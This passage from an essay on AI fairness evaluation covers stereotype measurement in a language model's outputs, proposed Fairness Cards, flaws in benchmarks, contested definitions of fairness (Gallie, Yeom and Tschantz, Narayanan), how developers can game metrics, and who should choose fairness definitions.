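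In one illustration, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four kinds of prompt. In the group with the highest rate for each kind, stereotype keywords appeared in 6.5% of job applicant descriptions, 23% of stories, 13% of workplace incident reports and 4% of personnel memos. An auditor with a 5% threshold would flag the model based on its stories but clear it based on its memos.

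The results for memos and for job applicants are close enough to the 5% line that chance could have put them on either side, since each rate comes from about 200 texts. The gap between stories and memos is too large for chance to explain. Rerunning the same prompts with only the random seed changed gave rates between 9.4% and 12.5%, so the measure looks fairly reliable, and the model probably uses more stereotype keywords in stories than in memos. Which result matters depends on whether people will use the model to write stories or memos. The alarm rule depends on the highest rate rather than the gap between groups, and the four groups had nearly the same rates over the whole experiment.

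Vladimirova and colleagues propose that every release of a generative model, and every paper that reports improved fairness, include a Fairness Card with eight fields.

| Field | What the card would disclose |
|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, date, and how the product differs from the underlying model |
| Intended use | Users, high-risk settings and uses to avoid |
| Harms | Which harms the evaluation covers, and from whose perspective |
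| Groups | Which groups and combinations, and how the evaluators identified them |
| Evaluation protocol | Prompts, settings, number of samples and treatment of refusals |
| Metrics and decision rules | Scoring models or annotator guidelines, and reasons for any pass mark |
| Mitigations | What the developers did to reduce bias, and what it cost |
| Monitoring | How they will check fairness after release and update the card |

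Academic papers could use a shorter version, while companies would have to cover the whole product, including its safety filters.

One objection is that the real causes of unfairness are biased training data and the choices companies make when they release a product. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that without a sound way to measure the result, nobody can tell whether better data has helped. That is a good reason to improve evaluation, but it doesn't show that poor evaluation is the main cause of unfairness. A company with an excellent test could still decide that fixing the problem was too expensive.

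### Whether disclosure can repair a bad definition

A Fairness Card would help a reader find a bad definition but wouldn't replace it. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that the cards standardize disclosure rather than fairness, that developers could pick flattering prompts, and that the cards don't settle disagreements about groups and harms.

None of the eight fields requires evaluators to state which differences between groups are justified. A team comparing stories about janitors with stories about office workers could complete the whole card, listing every prompt, naming the classifier, defending its pass mark and repeating the test with different seeds. The test would still count any difference in tone as unfair. A careful reader might notice this from the prompts, but a busy customer would probably look only at the score. Critics worry that a standard form could make such scores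 seem objective. A ninth field, where evaluators state which differences they accept and why, would make the gap harder to overlook.

Disclosure helps more when the definition is reasonable but unsuitable for a particular use. A publisher choosing a model to write children's stories could see from the model card that the low stereotype rate was measured on personnel memos, and ask for a test on stories.

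### Are rough benchmarks good enough?

Wallach and colleagues argue that current evaluations are no longer good enough now that people use generative AI in so many real settings, and that evaluators need a common method to know when two results are comparable. They are responding to people who have told them that the evaluations are flawed but "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. They also argue that a measure needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

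A stronger version of the objection concerns comparisons between models. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, an online discussion named after the paper, vlordier asked whether the makers of an evaluation tool had taken the paper's criticisms into account. Someone replied that most text benchmarks contain misspelled or debatable items. On this view, the important questions are whether better models do better on the same imperfect test and whether the improvement means anything.

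This is right when the flaws affect all models equally. In the earlier benchmark, where 40% of the pairs are flawed, an older model might prefer the stereotype in 80% of the sound pairs and a newer one in 70%. If both choose at random in the flawed pairs, they score 68% and 62%. The gap shrinks, but the newer model still scores better.

Now suppose that most of the flawed pairs have a typo in the sentence without the stereotype. The typos don't affect the older model's choices, but they make the newer model less likely to choose the misspelled sentence, so it picks the stereotype in 75% of these pairs. Its score rises to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 75% = 72%, and it looks more biased than the older model because it is more sensitive to typos. Correcting the typos would restore the right order.

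A flawed definition can cause the same problem, and proofreading won't fix it. If developers replace a model's insults with praise for resilience, a sentiment test will rank the new model above the old one. The new model may well be better, since most people would rather read praise than insults. But the test doesn't measure whether the model stereotypes less. To find that out, a team has to look at what the praise is for.

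## Whether a contested ideal can be fixed in a definition

A team can't define fairness once and for all, because people go on disagreeing about it after they have heard each other's arguments. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts are contested by nature, and that using them properly involves endless disputes about their proper use.

### Disputes that argument doesn't end

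Gallie imagines a bowling game with no points and no judges, where the team that plays best is the champion. One team specializes in speed, another in direction, another in spin, and each has supporters who consider its style the best way to play. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Everyone can admit that this team is the "effective" champion without agreeing that it plays best.

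People use a contested concept, in Gallie's sense, to praise an achievement that has several parts, which they can reasonably rank differently. What counts as achieving it also changes unpredictably with circumstances. People who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use against the alternatives. One of Gallie's examples is social justice, which some people understand as rewarding merit and others as cooperating to give everyone who contributes a decent life.

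People who disagree about an ideal may be using one name for two ideas, in which case separate names would end the argument. Gallie says a dispute is genuine only if all sides trace their use to an example whose authority they accept, and if competition between them plausibly helps to develop what was good in it. He admits that none of his real cases fits every condition perfectly. Fairness has no founding example as clear as a religion's, though both sides in the COMPAS dispute could appeal to the maxim of treating like cases alike. Separate names wouldn't have settled that dispute, because a court would still have to decide which errors to tolerate.

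Gallie doesn't conclude that one definition is as good as another, because he thinks an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert, and can give a wavering supporter a good reason to change sides. He also thinks that people who recognize a concept as contested should value rival uses of it as a source of criticism. He considers the possibility that people who lose hope of persuading their opponents will try to crush them instead, but replies that those people were never much interested in persuasion.

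### Disagreements about values and about data

Jacobs and Wallach apply Gallie's idea to fairness metrics. They see the debate over whether to compare groups or individuals as a disagreement about how much each person's experience should matter, and the COMPAS debate as a disagreement about whether equally reliable scores or equal error rates matter more.

People who share the same values can still choose different metrics if they disagree about the data. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler and colleagues described two opposing assumptions, which they called worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the records accurately reflect the quality that matters. Under "we're all equal", the groups don't differ in that quality, so any gap in the records comes from how people produced them.

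Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, worked out which metric suits each worldview. In one of their examples, a university wants to admit students who will succeed, and it measures success by graduation within six years. Suppose 60 of 100 students from one ethnic group graduate on time, compared with 40 of 100 from another. The table compares two hypothetical tools for predicting success.

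| | Tool that matches the records | Tool with equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to succeed, first group | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Predicted to succeed, second group | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| On-time graduates predicted to succeed | 60 of 60, 40 of 40 | 50 of 60, 40 of 40 |
| Others predicted to succeed | 0 of 40, 0 of 60 | 0 of 40, 10 of 60 |
| Separation | Pass | Fail |
| Demographic parity | Fail | Pass |

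Yeom and Tschantz say that a tool amplifies disparity if the gap in its predictions is larger than the gap in the quality that matters. If the records are accurate, the true gap is 20 points and the first tool doesn't amplify it. If the groups are equally likely to succeed, there is no true gap and the first tool creates a disparity. The records could still show a gap in that case if students in the second group more often had paid jobs and graduated in the seventh year.

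They prove that demographic parity always prevents amplification, but that it costs accuracy when the groups really differ. Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most

1 − ½ × (true gap)

which is 90% here if the records are right. The second tool reaches that limit. Separation allows perfect accuracy and prevents amplification if the records are right, but offers no such protection if they are biased. Equal predictive values, a form of sufficiency, don't prevent amplification under either worldview. A tool could predict success for nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other and still pass. That counts against the criterion only if the gap in predictions is what we care about.

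*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two worldviews contradict each other when the records show a gap. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either is often true, so they add a range of positions between them. If half the recorded gap is real, a tool's predictions may differ by up to half of it, or 10 points in the example. An evaluator who underestimates the real share loses accuracy, while overestimating it permits amplification.

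Nobody can determine the right share from the records, but evidence can narrow the disagreement. A study that followed students for ten years could show how many of the late graduates eventually succeeded. Similarly, Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime, which is a reason to distrust arrest records as a measure of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach are right that metrics involve values, but some disagreements over metrics are partly about facts.

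Even with better facts, the university would still have to decide whether graduating in seven years counts as success. Someone might also hold "we're all equal" as a policy rather than a belief about the data. They could accept that the groups differ in preparation and still want the university to treat them as equal, because the students didn't choose their schools.

### Too many uses for one definition

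A university has one decision to make about each applicant, while a general-purpose language model may help with admissions, medicine and email on the same day. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no fairness definition can cover all of this. Their main argument has three premises:

1. A fairness criterion applies to a particular population, use and set of groups.
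2. A general-purpose model has many populations and uses, and fairness requires different things in them.
3. Developers can't reliably change how a model treats a trait in one use without affecting others.

They conclude that such a model can't be fair in general. To support the second premise, they point out that a lender may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to consider gender. Deleting sensitive traits from the training text wouldn't help. In one of their examples, Alice has an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, and deleting the country would remove the reason her trip was easy.

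The third premise is the most likely to become outdated. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each context. Current models haven't shown that they can do this reliably, and Hy4 applied a hate speech definition unevenly, which is a reason for doubt.

Even if all three premises are true, evaluators can still define fairness separately for each use, as Anthis and colleagues recommend. The team testing reference letters did not need to know whether the underlying model was fair in general. The argument is still a good reason for customers to distrust a developer who calls a model "fair" based on one benchmark.

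One drawback of assessing fairness separately for each use is the amount of work. Twenty uses, ten populations and fifteen groups make 3,000 combinations to test. Anthis and colleagues hope AI can help with the testing, but warn that an AI evaluator could reinforce its own blind spots.

Models that each pass a fairness test can still produce unfair results when used together. One model might write letters that list equally many achievements for men and women, but more often describe teamwork for women and sales for men. Another might rank applicants from those letters without seeing their names, and give more weight to sales. Each model could pass its own test while women end up lower in the ranking, so evaluators also have to test the two together.

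Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive their conclusion mathematically, and that new frameworks might avoid the problem. They also leave open how far a model could satisfy several definitions, which may matter more in practice than whether it could fully satisfy them all.

### Judging the algorithm or the institution

Testing two models together may still be too narrow if people make the final decision. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat fairness as a property of the algorithm. His premises are that what happens to people depends on the whole institution, including the officials who read a score and the chance to appeal, and that an algorithm's statistics are at best loosely connected to those outcomes.

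Kentucky's experience with risk scores supports both premises. After courts introduced the scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Megan Stevenson traced the difference to the judges, a cause that an audit of the scores alone would have missed. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar increases in release.

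Narayanan also argues that comparing groups can distract from other wrongs. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial gap, jailing people for crimes they haven't committed might still be unjust. Hiring software can treat every group equally and still be useless. Journalists found that one video tool, Retorio, scored the same applicant much higher when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

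The premises are convincing, but they don't show that precise definitions are a mistake. Evaluators can measure who goes to jail instead of who gets a high score, and the Kentucky finding is itself a comparison of outcomes by race and county. Narayanan wants more research like this and admires a survey that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson concluded from the answers that no existing tool could identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining them.

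Another objection applies to definitions of any kind. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't rank their values in the abstract, because they learn what they would give up for speed or accuracy only by comparing actual policies. If he was right, a team that writes its definition first and never returns to it will probably get it wrong.

Teams can avoid this by revising the definition as they see results, which Wallach and colleagues already expect them to do. The letter evaluators didn't discover that they disagreed until they had to say which letters to compare. Narayanan similarly proposes that institutions state their goals explicitly, but work them out while building and testing a model.

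### Like cases in an unjust society

In *Proceed with Caution* (2021), philosophers Annette Zimmermann and Chad Lee-Stronach object to definitions that leave out how people came to be in their present position. They describe a mortgage lender whose model predicts defaults accurately and gives the same answer to people with the same credit risk, whatever their race or sex. If credit risk is the justifying factor, the lender could satisfy fair equality of chances.

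The model refuses three applications that carry the same high risk. One is from a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Another is from a couple who live near a polluting highway in a district where lenders once refused loans on racial grounds. The third is from an applicant who has faced no such disadvantage.

The argument's premises are that a just procedure treats like cases alike, that whether two cases are alike depends partly on what injustice has done to the people in them, and that the model and most formal fairness criteria leave those effects out. It follows that the lender's procedure is unjust even though its predictions are accurate and it passes its own test.

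Someone who thinks a lender should consider only repayment will reject the second premise. Someone who accepts it can change the justifying factor, for example by not counting employment gaps caused by childcare problems. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach concede that many formal methods could accommodate such changes, and measures of neighborhood deprivation could supply some of the missing information.

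They don't think any amendment would be enough by itself, because people would still have to judge which cases are alike. They ask loan officers not to act on a prediction without further thought. An officer should consider whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another, and whether a lower interest rate or other help is possible. If the officer can't tell how far injustice has affected an applicant, the officer should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while learning more.

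This advice has a drawback that they only partly address. They answer the worry that caution is slow by saying that efficiency matters little when it helps to sustain injustice. But two officers could also reach opposite decisions about the same single mother, which the maxim about like cases is meant to prevent. If the lender wrote down how officers should treat her, it would have a better definition, which others could inspect and criticize. The objection seems to support revising definitions and allowing appeals more than doing without definitions.

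### When a definition becomes a target

Publishing a definition lets people criticize it, but it also lets organizations learn how to pass. Once a score brings rewards, people may look for the easiest way to raise it, which may leave the unfairness in place. Schools did this when they manipulated the results used to calculate their teachers' scores.

Demographic parity is especially easy to satisfy without making decisions fairer. *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020) points out that a developer can close the gap between groups by changing outcomes at random. A lender that approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants could equalize the rates by randomly choosing ten approved white applicants to reject and ten rejected Black applicants to approve. Some people would then lose loans they could have repaid, and others would get loans they couldn't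 repay.

Yeom and Tschantz give a more extreme case. If half of each group would succeed, a tool that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other still selects half of each. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favor a group because of one feature and penalize it because of another, so the two biases cancel out in the totals.

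Evaluators can catch the first two tricks by also checking accuracy within each group. They would have to examine how the model uses each feature to catch Ferrara's trick. But every extra test gives developers another target, and companies can also choose which tests to advertise. According to Narayanan, makers of hiring software promote their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance.

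Yeom and Tschantz recommend treating a failed test as a reason to investigate rather than a number to fix. That works for a company that wants to find its own problems, but a regulator will usually need a pass mark for a company that doesn't. The regulator could publish the definition but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly, as examination boards do. Keeping the definition secret as well would make cheating harder, but it would also prevent the people the definition is meant to protect from objecting to it.

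### Who should choose

In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in some neighborhoods, and journalists found that the share of Black residents who lived in these areas was less than half the share of white residents who did. The company said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates the effects of past racial inequality. But he thinks scholars can't settle how much of the gap Amazon should close, because they could produce a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He wants democratic politics, including public debate outside elections, to decide.

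When a definition of fairness is chosen democratically, the majority may prefer one that suits itself. Narayanan notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States. Legal rights can protect a minority from some of these choices, but they also limit what anyone can do to help it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out a job-related test because of a racial gap in the results. An employer who considers demographic parity the right ideal may therefore not be free to impose it.

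Experts can show that two criteria conflict, or how much meeting one of them reduces accuracy, but that doesn't entitle them to decide whether the tradeoff is acceptable. In Narayanan's example of organ transplants, the move to algorithms has put getting the most benefit from each organ ahead of other moral considerations, apparently without much public awareness or debate.

Developers often choose the definition of fairness by default, because someone has to write the code. They know what the system can do, but in public services they lack the authority to set its goals, and they may settle on whichever definition is easiest to build. Affected communities know more about how a system hurts people, but they may know less about its errors, and other people bear some of the burden of the remedy.

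It makes sense to divide the work. A legislature can set minimum standards, affected people can help to define the harm, and experts can check whether the measure fits the definition. When they disagree, someone still has to decide, and for a public service that should be someone voters can remove.

### What participation changes

The Stanford hospital interviews drew attention to patients with limited English, which is some evidence that consulting people changes which groups an evaluation covers. They don't show whether the hospital's tools became fairer as a result. A better test would have two teams define the same harm, one with members of the affected group and one without, and compare what each definition missed.

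Consultation can also raise ideas of fairness that specialists rarely consider. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) describes a survey that included "quantitative parity", under which each group gets the same number of benefits whatever its size. If 900 people from one group and 100 from another apply for 50 places, each group gets 25. Each applicant then has a 2.8% chance of a place in the larger group and a 25% chance in the smaller one. Demographic parity would give the groups 45 and 5 places. The paper suggests that no metric may be best for everyone in every situation.

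The same may be true within a community. Gallie's examples include Christians of different denominations, who accept the same tradition but dispute what a Christian life is. Suppose that 55 of 100 disabled people on a panel find it demeaning when a chatbot calls them "inspirational", and 45 like it. A majority vote would record the phrase as demeaning and discard the other 45 answers. If most of the objectors were young and most of the others old, it would also treat the younger members' view as the whole community's.

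Evaluators could report the split instead, or calculate the chatbot's score under each view. If both scores fell after an update, the disagreement wouldn't matter for judging the update. If one rose and the other fell, the developers would have to choose between the views, and they should say which one they followed. They might avoid the problem by letting users set the chatbot's tone, but a platform can't do the same when it decides whether everyone may see a post.

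### Stating a value and defending it

Writing down a choice of values lets people argue about the choice, but doesn't make it a good one. The company with the reference-letter system could state that it judges letters by the managers' notes because improving the notes would cost too much. Its employees would then know what it had decided, and could still think the decision was wrong.

To defend the choice, the company would have to show that its facts were right, for instance that better notes would be expensive. It would also have to explain why saving that money matters more than an employee's chance of another job, and apply the same reasoning when men are the ones who lose out. Its reasons would meet Gallie's standard if they had some force even with people who still prefer the other definition.

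The authority to choose a definition is also separate from the quality of the definition. A legislature with that authority may choose a poor one, and a philosopher with a better argument still has no right to impose another. Like the supporters in Gallie's game, people can accept that a definition is in force without accepting that it is the best. An employee who lost a job offer because of a thin letter could admit that the company followed its published rule and still ask it to change the rule.
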